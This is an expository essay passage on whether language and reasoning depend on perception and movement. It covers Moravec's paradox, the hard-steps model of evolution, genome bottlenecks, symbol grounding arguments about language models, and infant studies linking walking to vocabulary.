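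Kirsh accepted that perception alone can guide quite complicated behaviour. His example was a jigsaw puzzle. A player can see whether a piece fits, and a correct move never spoils a later one, so there is no need to plan ahead. Perception is enough when the surroundings offer sufficient clues to the next step and a step that looks right will not lead to disaster later. He listed five kinds of activity that fail this test:

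- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, as when someone takes precautions against a future danger
- using information that doesn't depend on one's own viewpoint, as in following a new recipe or taking advice
- solving problems, such as how to rearrange a refrigerator to fit in a new pot
- creative activity that no stimulus dictates, including much of language, music and mime

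Even making tea involves several of these. Pouring and stirring may need only the sort of control Brooks built into his robots. But someone has to work out how many people want tea and whether there are enough cups and biscuits. Loading the tray takes foresight too, because the best place for a plate depends on what else the tray has to hold and the route to the parlour.

Success with insect-like robots therefore didn't convince Kirsh that the same method would lead to higher abilities. The robots wandered, avoided obstacles and followed corridors, tasks for which local clues are enough. More layers of the same kind would add more such tasks. He imagined a robot that recognised a Coke can by a streak of red and a shiny curved surface. This would not help it pick up a coffee cup, so its builders would have to add another layer for cups. A person sees what cans and cups have in common, and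 Kirsh thought a machine would need more general representations to do the same.

Brooks's partial answer was that his robots should be allowed to improve gradually. He wrote that nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains, and that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. One of his robots, Toto, already did a little more than react to what it was perceiving. It assigned part of its network to each wall or corridor it recognised, linked the parts for neighbouring places, and could use this map to travel to a place when someone pressed a button. But mapping corridors is far from predicting what another person will do, and Brooks's request for patience is not evidence that his method will achieve that.

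Kirsh also had a different explanation for why higher skills appeared so quickly. Once people could talk, they could store knowledge and teach it to their children, and culture transmits information much faster than genes do. Farming, writing and expert knowledge, the last items in Brooks's chronology, are all products of culture. People developed them quickly because they already had language, so the speed is little evidence of how easily language itself evolved.

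All this counts against the claim about ease, but not the claim about necessity, because Kirsh agreed that the higher activities rest on reliable systems for controlling the body. He was, though, writing about people and household robots, which have bodies to control.

### Whether reasoning needs a body

Moravec had better evidence than the timetable for a link between movement and intelligence. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) compared mammals, birds, and octopuses and squid, three groups that became intelligent separately. Most molluscs are slow, nearly blind shellfish, but octopuses and squid are fast molluscs with good eyes and large brains, which they evolved independently of mammals. In one film, an octopus faced a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probed the bowl for a while, then wrapped some of its arms around the glass and another around the cork,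 pulled the cork out and ate the lobster.

Moravec's explanation was that a moving animal keeps meeting new situations, so it benefits from general methods, whereas a stationary one can rely on a few specialised responses. The separate origins of intelligence make it plausible that movement favours its evolution. They don't show the same for language, which no octopus or bird has. Moravec concluded only that these pressures "perhaps" marked "one route" to intelligence for machines, which leaves room for others.

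Such reasoning had already met an objection. In an earlier essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec had described the advantages of nerve networks as apparently overwhelming, because all animals of more than a few cells have them. A reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), survives in the files of John McCarthy, Moravec's doctoral supervisor, who evidently wrote it. McCarthy called the argument fallacious, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He added that evolution had apparently taken most of its time over the lowest forms of life, perhaps even over single cells that had not yet evolved sex. Artificial neural networks did become the basis of language models, so Moravec's hunch was a good one. McCarthy's logical point still holds, because animals can show that a design works but not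 that it is the only one that does.

Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed studying software robots, or *softbots*, instead of physical ones. Brooks had argued that researchers should study complete agents in real environments. Etzioni replied that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for such research. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and softbots could act in them at much lower cost. Researchers could then study planning without first having to solve the mechanics of vision and movement. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described a softbot that sent mail, transferred files and used internet search tools as its sensors.

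A softbot has no sensorimotor competence, because its environment isn't physical, but it has much of what Brooks valued in a body. He liked to say that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look again doesn't need an internal record that might be out of date. A program that can list the files in a directory has the same advantage. Some of the benefits Brooks attributed to physical grounding may therefore come from acting in any environment that responds. The softbots were far from having language, so in 1993 this gave reason to doubt the necessity claim but didn't refute it.

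The more recent case for necessity comes from Narayanan, a critic of Moravec's paradox. He speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could learn without the abilities that animal brains built up over hundreds of millions of years. His evidence is that the symbolic programs Moravec admired, such as the 1970s planner STRIPS, worked in closed domains with fixed rules and failed elsewhere. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which was hard to give machines. But he also suggests explanations unrelated to biology. A chess program learns from immediate, accurate feedback on millions of games, while legal arguments have no comparable source of feedback. Medical reasoning may be limited by current medical knowledge.

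Only the first of these suggestions favours dependency. Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning able to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". Dependency would explain such a gap, but so would a shortage of feedback or of knowledge. Even if reasoning does depend on older abilities, a machine might learn what it needs from the writings of people who had those abilities, without needing to have them itself.

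## Whether evolutionary time measures difficulty

Brooks and Moravec both judged how hard an ability is to produce by how long it took to evolve. That length of time depends on where we start counting. Language appeared about six million years after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, but nearly 600 million years after the first nerve cells. Animals with compound eyes and jointed legs appeared only 50 to 80 million years after the first nerve cells. If we count from the first nerve cells, seeing and walking evolved quickly and language slowly, which is the opposite of what Brooks concluded.

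Brooks counted from the first cells to get billions of years for the evolution of perception and movement. As McCarthy had pointed out to Moravec, most of that time apparently went into the evolution of the lowest forms of life, and much of it may have gone into the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that engineers don't need to reinvent that chemistry, because computers run on electricity.

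The split from chimpanzees is no better as a starting point, because how hard language was to evolve can't depend on which of our relatives later became extinct. That split matters only because chimpanzees are our closest living relatives. By the same reasoning, we would count from about half a million years ago if Neanderthals had survived, and from more than 67 million years ago if every other primate had died out.

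Ideally, we would start timing the evolution of language from the point when everything it needs was in place. But finding that point requires knowing what language needs, which is the question in dispute.

### Improbable steps in a limited time

Even when measured from the right starting point, the time a trait took to evolve can be a misleading guide to its difficulty. The physicist Brandon Carter showed why in the 1980s, while considering whether intelligent life is common in the universe. People can only find themselves on a planet where every step needed to produce them has already happened. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would live on one of those planets, and their fossil record would show each step finished in time.

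A *hard step* is an evolutionary change so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares it to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen.

Suppose that *n* hard steps must happen in a fixed order before a planet becomes uninhabitable, and call the time available *T*. Once the previous step has happened, each step has a constant small chance of happening in any given year. If the expected wait for a step is τ, the probability density for a wait of length *w* is

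(1/τ) × e^(−w/τ)

A wait in a successful history cannot exceed *T*, and τ is much larger than *T*, so the exponential part stays close to 1. For a step with an expected wait of 100 billion years and a window of 5 billion, it never falls below 0.95. The density is therefore nearly constant at 1/τ, and the step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the window.

We multiply the densities for the steps to get the density for a whole history, which is about 1/(τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ) whatever the dates of the steps. So among planets where all the steps succeed, every possible set of dates is about equally likely. The dates are distributed like *n* points picked at random on a line of length *T* and numbered from left to right. The difficulty of the steps determines how many planets succeed, but has almost no effect on when the steps happen on those planets.

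The darts divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, counting the one after the last dart. If *n* + 1 darts are thrown at random at a circle of circumference *T*, the gaps between them have the same average length, because nothing distinguishes one gap from another. Cutting the circle at one dart and straightening it gives a line with *n* random darts on it, so the gaps on the line also have the same average length. Each step therefore takes *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, and the same amount of time is left over at the end. The economist Robin Hanson noticed in 1998 that this holds even if some steps are far harder than others, as he recalls in *New Hard Steps Results* on his blog Overcoming Bias.

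For example, suppose a planet is habitable for 5 billion years and that two hard steps are needed, one a hundred times harder than the other. An easy step comes before them:

| Step | Expected wait with unlimited time | Average wait on planets where every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 million years | about 10 million years |
| Hard | 100 billion years | about 1.7 billion years |
| Much harder | 10,000 billion years | about 1.7 billion years |

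Only about one planet in 80,000 would complete the sequence. On those planets, the time each hard step took would vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 billion years. So if perception and language were both hard steps, we could not use the time each took to tell which was harder.

The result doesn't apply to easy steps, which take roughly their natural time, so a very short wait is good evidence that a step was easy. In this example, the chance that a particular hard step would take less than six million years is about one in 400. If language took six million years once everything else was ready, Brooks was probably right to call it easy. But the chance that a hard step would take less than 600 million years is more than one in five, so someone who starts the clock at the first nerve cells can conclude almost nothing from the wait.

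Researchers who use Carter's model generally count people among the hard steps. Carter favoured six steps: the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals, and human civilisation. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, compared eight published lists. All eight included human beings or their intelligence, and only one included a precursor of the eye. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, estimated that the expected times for major transitions, including intelligence, probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. People have therefore used much the same dates to argue for the opposite of the ease claim, though this doesn't prove that language was hard to evolve.

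### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues doubt that hard steps are needed to explain the dates. They propose that each major change came fairly soon after conditions on the Earth's surface first allowed it. On this view, humans arrived late because the planet took a long time to become fit for them.

Mills and colleagues' main example is oxygen. The Earth's atmosphere had almost none for nearly the first half of the planet's history. Levels rose permanently between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, after bacteria had evolved a form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, but remained well below today's for more than a billion years. They settled near the present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Mills and colleagues infer from the highest places where people live permanently that humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present oxygen level. If so, nobody could have lived on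 Earth for long during the first 91 per cent of its history.

Animals can manage with much less oxygen, with the minimum estimated at around 0.1 to 1 per cent of the present level. Geologists disagree about whether the atmosphere reached that level long before animals appeared or only shortly before. An experiment with yeast that grows in clusters suggests that a little oxygen might be worse than none for evolving larger size. The clusters evolved to be much larger with no oxygen and with 72 per cent of the present level, but stayed near their original size at 27 per cent. It is unclear whether this applies to animals, because their single-celled ancestors probably had whip-like tails, which could have driven water and oxygen through a colony.

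If lack of oxygen did hold animals back, much of the wait before they appeared reflects how long the atmosphere took to change, not how hard it is to see or walk. But oxygen can't explain why language came so much later than eyes and legs. There has been enough oxygen for people to breathe for about 400 million years, and for almost all of that time no animal talked.

Carter considered oxygen in 2007 and didn't think it was independent of the hard steps. He favoured the idea that sex allowed life to diversify into forms that buried more carbon when they died, which left more oxygen in the air. Hanson defended the model in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, also on Overcoming Bias. He granted that any single change might have waited for the right environment, but pointed out that the big changes are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps about as long as the billion years or so that the Earth has left.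 The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, and he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard steps model, and their explanation can be combined with it. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) adds delays of hundreds of millions of years after certain steps, while their effects transformed the planet. The revised model needs only two or three hard steps. Brooks's inference from time to difficulty fails under any of these accounts, because a hard step takes about the same time however hard it is, and the time a delayed step takes depends on the delay rather than on the step's difficulty.

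Another way to measure difficulty is to count how often something evolved, though this has problems too. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times and language apparently only once, which suggests that eyes were easier. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that all eyes use a family of light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor, so the 40 origins were not fully independent. A single known origin also doesn't show that language was improbable. Mills and colleagues suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives before our own species took over the niche and drove the others to extinction, which would leave only one surviving case to count.

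### What selection could have perfected

The best defence of the argument from time relies more on the amount of selection than on the number of years. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, builds on Moravec's explanation of why people see so much better than they reason. He adds that evolution refines an old ability thoroughly only if it has also mattered a great deal for survival. Basic communication is old too, but Erdil thinks it was under little pressure to improve before human culture, because being good at it brings little benefit when everyone else in the species is bad at it.

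Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive today, and that animals have roughly 10²⁵ nerve cells between them. Before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ nerve cells between them. So at any one time evolution was acting on about ten million times as many animal nerve cells as human ones.

These figures overstate the case somewhat. Our ancestors separated from those of insects more than half a billion years ago, so later mutations that improved insects' eyes did nothing for ours. But our own ancestors were finding food and avoiding predators throughout that period, so selection acted on their senses and limbs for far longer than it did on grammar.

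Erdil's argument makes it plausible that human perception is more refined than human reasoning, but it doesn't follow that perception was harder to evolve in the first place. Selection can keep improving eyes for half a billion years whether or not the first useful eye was hard to evolve. Erdil also acknowledges that the extra time would have added nothing if evolution had quickly found the best possible design.

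The argument also implies that a company wanting quick results would start with language, which differs from Brooks's advice to engineers. People are very well designed for seeing and handling things, so a machine must meet a higher standard to match them there than in language and mathematics. Erdil was therefore not surprised that engineers had built fluent chatbots before autonomous robots.

The size of the genome also limits how much evolution could have stored. According to *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023), the human brain has about 86 billion neurons with around 7,000 connections each, or some 600 trillion in total. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes.

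A complete list of the brain's wiring would have to identify the neuron at the far end of each connection. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 37 bits, so the list would fill nearly three million gigabytes, almost four million times the capacity of the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise puts the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more. Much of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain, and we share a good part of it with plants.

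The genome can't contain a finished set of connections for seeing or walking, so it has to contain rules for growing a brain and changing it through experience. Erdil concludes that evolution was closer to designing a neural network and its training method than to training the network. Hundreds of millions of years of selection did not give us a vast store of sensorimotor knowledge, because the genome could not carry it from one generation to the next.

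Compact rules can still produce complex behavior. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, note that soon after birth a spider can build a web and a whale can swim. According to *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), evolution compresses powerful biases about what to learn into the genome, so no animal starts as a blank slate. The size of the genome doesn't limit how hard those biases were to find, just as a safe's combination can be short and still take months to guess.

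### Skills that evolution never selected for

If evolution gave people good biases for learning, those biases could be more or less specialised. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, discussed this in Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. He was trying to explain why people need so much less data than AI models to learn something, and he considered whether evolution had supplied a *prior*, a built-in head start on a particular kind of problem.

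Sutskever thought there was a strong case that evolution had helped equip people for vision, hearing and locomotion. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they can already see very well when they start. He recalled being keen on cars at five, and thought he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and hasn't seen much of the world. All our ancestors needed to see and move, so evolution may account for most of our ability to do both.

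Sutskever doubted that the same explanation works for language, mathematics and programming. Patel remarked that AI models were already better than the average person at all three, but that people still seemed to be better at learning. Sutskever argued that if people learn quickly and reliably in a field too recent to have shaped human evolution, they probably have a better general way of learning and not just a complicated prior for each skill.

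The argument is strongest for programming, because language may be old enough for selection to have adapted people to it, as genetic findings by Casten and colleagues hint. But even programming may draw on older abilities. A programmer who pictures data moving through a system could be using parts of the brain that evolved for navigation. People also design programming languages to be easy for people to learn, so human learners look better than they would on a neutral test.

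If Sutskever is right, the long history of perception and movement explains less about human intelligence than Moravec supposed. Engineers would need to discover a better method of learning, and could look for it in mathematics as well as in robotics. But his argument doesn't show when that method evolved. It may have arisen in animals that had to learn their way around, as Sutton's remarks about squirrels suggest, and people may then have applied it to algebra. In that case, much of the human ability to learn evolved before language. Not all of it can have, because squirrels can't learn algebra, even though their ancestors had to see and climb for as long as ours did.

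## The argument that words get their meaning from perception

The order in which perception and language evolved gives little reason to think that language needs perception. A better argument starts from what words mean. If someone explains the word "horse" in other words, the explanation helps only a listener who knows what those words mean, and explaining those words raises the same problem. So anyone who understands a language must have connected some of its words directly to things in the world, and the obvious way to do that is to perceive those things. If this is right, it applies to machines as well as animals, which makes it the best case for constitutive dependency.

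*Symbol grounding* means connecting a symbol to what it stands for through something other than more symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how a system that handles only symbols could do this.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

Harnad took his first example from the philosopher John Searle, who published it in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with rules for answering Chinese writing. The rules refer only to the shapes of the characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to write answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. A computer running the same rules would do nothing more than he does, so Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either. His critics mostly grant that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but some reply that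 the whole system of man, rules and records might.

Harnad's example was a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up one string of characters and finds only more strings to look up. Harnad thought it would be difficult to learn Chinese this way as a second language, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thought nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as someone trying to.

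Harnad's solution was to connect the simplest words to the senses. A learner sees many animals, finds out which ones people call horses, and gradually picks out the features that distinguish horses from mules and giraffes. He suggested that an artificial neural network could learn these features. Once the learner can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes. It can then identify the first zebra it sees, because "zebra" is connected to the senses through "horse" and "stripes".

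Searle didn't think that senses would help a computer understand. When critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and microphones, he answered that these would supply "just more Chinese", as *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) recounts. The man in the room would only have more symbols to shuffle. Harnad (2024) disagrees in *Language Writ Large*. He argues that Searle can take the computer's place because a program is the same whether a machine or a man with a rulebook runs it, but that nobody can replace a robot's light sensors by working through its instructions on paper.

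The Chinese room therefore gives weaker support to constitutive dependency than readers might expect. If Searle is right, a machine could see and move as well as any animal and still understand nothing, so his argument, unlike Harnad's version of it, gives us no reason to think that machines fail to understand because they lack perception.

### How many words need grounding

Harnad and several colleagues later turned the dictionary example into mathematics. Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, treat a dictionary as a directed graph, a network of points joined by arrows. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from every word in a definition to the word it defines. Here is a dictionary of six words, ignoring grammatical ones such as "a" and "not":

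| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| big | not small |
| small | not big |
| horse | a big pony |
| pony | a small horse |
| carthorse | a big horse |
| Shetland | a small pony |

No definition uses "carthorse" or "Shetland", so we can set them aside. The researchers call the four remaining words the *kernel*. They form two loops, because "big" and "small" define each other, and so do "horse" and "pony". A reader who knows neither word in a loop can't learn either from the dictionary, so readers have to know at least one word from each loop beforehand.

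One word from each is also enough. Someone who knows "big" and "horse" can work out "small", then "pony", then the other two. Two of the six words therefore need grounding. They could also be "small" and "pony", but not "horse" and "pony", because the reader would then never learn "big" or "small".

Blondin Massé and colleagues proved the same rule for every dictionary. A set of words is enough to define all the others if and only if it includes at least one word from every loop. Such a set is enough because a reader who knows it can start with any unknown word, move to an unknown word in its definition, and so on. Every loop contains a known word, so this trail of unknown words can't return to a word it has already passed. The dictionary is finite, so the trail must end at a word whose definition the reader fully understands. The reader learns that word and starts again.

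Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, looked for the smallest such sets in four English dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (8.9%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (7.5%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12.0%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |
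| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (11.5%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |

The paper rounds the share in the last column to about 1 per cent. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing produced sets that are close to the smallest possible but may not be the smallest. The six-word dictionary has four different minimal sets, and every dictionary in the table has a vast number.

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues made two large simplifications: they used only the first meaning of each word, and they ignored grammar and word order. In practice, a person who knew just the 373 words would struggle with the Cambridge dictionary. The researchers expect people to keep learning words through a mix of experience and explanation throughout their lives.

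A more serious limitation is that the graphs show how many words must get their meaning from something other than definitions, but not what that something is. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), an earlier study of the same kind, describes it as "probably direct sensorimotor experience" but doesn't pursue the question. If that is right, we might expect the kernel to consist largely of names for things that people can see and touch. The four dictionaries fit this expectation only partly. People tend to learn kernel words younger and use them more often than other words. But most of the kernel is a single block of words that all lead to one another through definitions, and the words in this block are on average no more concrete than words outside the kernel. Only the words in the small clusters around the block are more concrete.

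### The octopus on the telegraph line

Harnad originally criticized programs that follow explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Language models calculate with long lists of numbers instead, but they derive those numbers from text, so much the same problem arises. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between people's words and what they intend to communicate.

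They illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never come across the objects involved.

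The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their retelling of the story, the castaways may never notice the change. The prediction that the octopus would fail now looks wrong, but the claim about meaning doesn't depend on it, and one can still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing, however good they are.

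An octopus is also a strange choice of animal for showing that meaning requires a body, because octopuses see well and are very good with their arms. The one in Moravec's film uncorked the lobster's fishbowl. The octopus on the telegraph line can also perceive and move well, but its eyes and arms haven't given it any link between the signals and coconuts. It is still unsettled whether such a link has to run through the speaker's own senses.

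### Borrowing a word's reference

Most people use many words for things they have never perceived, and philosophers have a well-developed account of how that is possible. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply it to machines. Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything. Now suppose that a student called Luke reads the same sentence in a very short article and texts it to a friend. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

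Luke has only one substantive belief about Peano, and it is true of Gödel, not Peano. Luke's use of the name still refers to Peano, because he learned it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. The same seems to be true of words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they are mistaken, so their word must still refer to beeches. In effect, these speakers rely on others who can tell the trees apart.

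Language models also get their words from people. Mandelkern and Linzen argue, without claiming to prove it, that this may be enough for the words to refer, regardless of what the model has perceived. Whether it is enough depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, which may require at least an unspoken intention to use words as the others do. They leave open whether a language model can have such an intention. They warn against asking more of a machine than of a small child, who can refer to things without a clear idea of a community of speakers.

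One objection is that Luke has met many people, and that someone who confuses elms with beeches has seen trees. They rely on others to fix what some of their words refer to, whereas a language model depends on other speakers for all of its words. Mandelkern and Linzen respond with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends the replies he forms in his head. Izzy learns to use it, and writes such things as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to accept that his words refer. But Izzy is human, and readers may attribute intentions to him that they would hesitate to attribute to a program.

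Community reference also leaves part of Harnad's problem unsolved. A shared history can explain how a word comes to refer to horses, but not how a learner finds out that it does. The words in Harnad's Chinese dictionary already refer to things, since they have the same history as the words of any Chinese speaker, but a reader who doesn't know Chinese still can't understand them.

### What relations among words can supply

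Perhaps a learner could find out from the relations among words. The six-word dictionary shows why this is hard but not hopeless. If we swap "big" with "small", "horse" with "pony", and "carthorse" with "Shetland" throughout, we get the same set of definitions. So even a reader who already had all six ideas, and only needed to match them to the words, couldn't tell whether "big" meant big or small.

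But only those two ways of matching the words to the ideas fit the definitions. If someone pointed at a boulder and said "big", the reader could work out all six words. A learner who relied on definitions alone would already have to know two of the words. The relations among the words therefore helped ground them, though this reader was given a lot to start with.

Real languages are much less symmetrical than this dictionary, and language models learn from how people use words in vast numbers of sentences, not just from definitions. Some of what they learn matches the structure of colours and of physical space. Mollo and Millière still doubt that relations between words are enough, because many different networks of words could each be consistent, and something outside the network has to determine which one is about our world. They allow a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or",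 whose meaning may be entirely their role in reasoning. Harnad also exempts grammatical words such as "if", because they don't name things one can point to.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for at least five different things. *The Vector Grounding Problem* separates them, with "dog" as the example:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
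|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | the speaker's own representations of how dogs look, sound or feel |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | the same idea in another speaker, once the two have made sure they understand each other |
| Epistemic | a store of facts about dogs |

Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, a connection between representations and the things they refer to, solves Harnad's problem of how words get their meaning. A mental picture of a horse is also a representation, so something has to make it a picture of horses. Harnad's answer in 1990 was that horses cause the picture through the eyes. But then the causal connection makes it a picture of horses, and a causal connection could run through something other than the senses.

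In one thought experiment, implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a neural network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link words with sights and movements as richly as any person does. But like a language model, it would have learned only from records of people's contact with the world.

Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training has preserved it for that reason. Text carries information about the world because the people who write it live there. Most people also know about enriched uranium only through others. Companies train their models to give accurate answers, which favours internal states that track the facts. In a post about the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which appeared in 2026,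 Mollo and Millière acknowledge that models differ substantially from living things because they depend completely on other people's contact with the world. They still hold that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

The condition about training seems the more doubtful. People who rate a model's answers reward what they believe, so their ratings could favour states that track human opinion instead of the facts. This worry is smaller when the test does not depend on opinion, such as running a program the model has written. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

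### Competence and understanding

Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. For constitutive dependency, it matters a good deal whether perception is necessary for using language or only for understanding it.

Harnad, the person most closely associated with the grounding problem, has recently applied it to ChatGPT. *Language Writ Large*, most of which is a conversation with GPT-4, argues that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes because its words have no direct connection to things. Harnad holds that learning from words always depends on learning from the senses, but he is surprised by how much ChatGPT can do. His hunch is that such large amounts of language have regularities that make up for some of the missing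 grounding, for example because sentences partly resemble the situations they describe.

Harnad distinguishes two tests for a machine. Turing's test requires it to converse as a person does, and a harder test requires it to deal with the physical world as a person does too. He grants that GPT-4 is astoundingly good with words, so he evidently doesn't think a machine needs perception to converse well. He thinks it lacks grounding and also lacks feeling, which he counts as part of understanding because it feels like something to understand a sentence. He adds that nobody knows why a robot that passed the harder test would need to feel anything. If the machine lacks feeling, it isn't clear that cameras and hands would provide it.

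Someone can still defend constitutive dependency by saying that words express nothing unless the speaker understands them. Like the reply that a machine only "schminks", this turns a claim about what machines can do into a claim about what we should call it, which observation can do little to settle. Philosophers haven't settled it either. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that language models already understand language in an elementary sense, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided.

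### Perception without movement

Even if every speaker did need grounding, the argument would mostly support a need for perception rather than movement. To ground "horse" in Harnad's way, a system has to recognise horses. A program on a desktop computer can learn to do that from labelled photographs without being able to move, so grounding the word this way requires much less than sensorimotor competence.

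Harnad and his colleagues give action a role. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say that categorising means doing the right thing with the right kind of thing, which for an animal might mean eating it or running away. But they add that for a creature with language the right thing may be to name it, and a machine can do that without moving. Words such as "heavy" and "push" are more likely to depend on movement, since watching other people lift and shove things may not teach a learner everything they mean. Nobody has shown that a language must include such words in its grounding set, and the dictionary studies suggest that the set can be chosen in many ways. This also makes it doubtful that any particular sense is necessary, and blind and deaf-blind people do learn to talk or sign.

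The dictionary argument still supports an inherited dependency on perception, at least for words about the physical world. It shows that such words can't all have got their meaning from one another, so somebody had to connect some of them to things. It doesn't show that every later speaker has to do so again, and hardly anyone does with "Peano" or "uranium". A community whose members had never perceived anything, and had nobody to borrow words from, might conceivably have had words for "and", "or" and the numbers, but it is hard to see how it could have had a word for horses.

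## Language in people with little sight, hearing or movement

A child still has to learn the connection between the word "horse" and horses, even if other people have already made it. If developmental dependency is true, the child needs certain perceptual or motor skills first. Most children start to reach, crawl, walk and talk within a year or so, which makes it hard to tell which of these skills depend on which, but illness and disability sometimes affect some of them and not others.

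### Walking and first words

Babies tend to take their first steps and say their first words at around a year old. Walle and Campos (2013) looked for a connection between the two in *Infant Language Development Is Related to the Acquisition of Walking*. Every two weeks from the age of 10 months to 13 and a half months, the parents of 44 babies reported which of 396 words their child understood or said. After adjusting for age, Walle and Campos estimated that babies understood about 76 words while still crawling, 87 when they began to walk and 96 two weeks later. They then compared 38 crawlers with 37 walkers, all about 12 and a half months old. Out of a shorter list of 89 words, the walkers understood 34 on average and the crawlers 19.

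Walking might help because it frees a baby's hands to carry things to a parent, who then names them. But Walle and Campos acknowledge that they can't show that walking causes vocabulary to grow, since some change in the brain could lead to both and researchers can't choose at random which babies will walk. Walle and Campos cite experiments in which randomly chosen babies who couldn't yet crawl controlled a motorised device. This affected the babies' psychological development, but the experiments did not concern vocabulary.

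Later studies disagree about whether babies who can walk are ahead in language. *Parent‐Reported Relations Between Vocabulary and Motor Development in Infancy* (Frewin, Gerson and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found walkers ahead in both China and the United States, and another that found no difference. Moore, Dailey and colleagues (2019) recorded 44 babies at home every month and also questioned their parents. At the age when roughly half the babies could walk, the walkers had no reliable advantage in vocabulary, and babies who walked early didn't tend to talk early. Pointing seemed more closely related to vocabulary. Ten-month-olds who pointed, according to their parents, understood about 45 more words than those who didn't.

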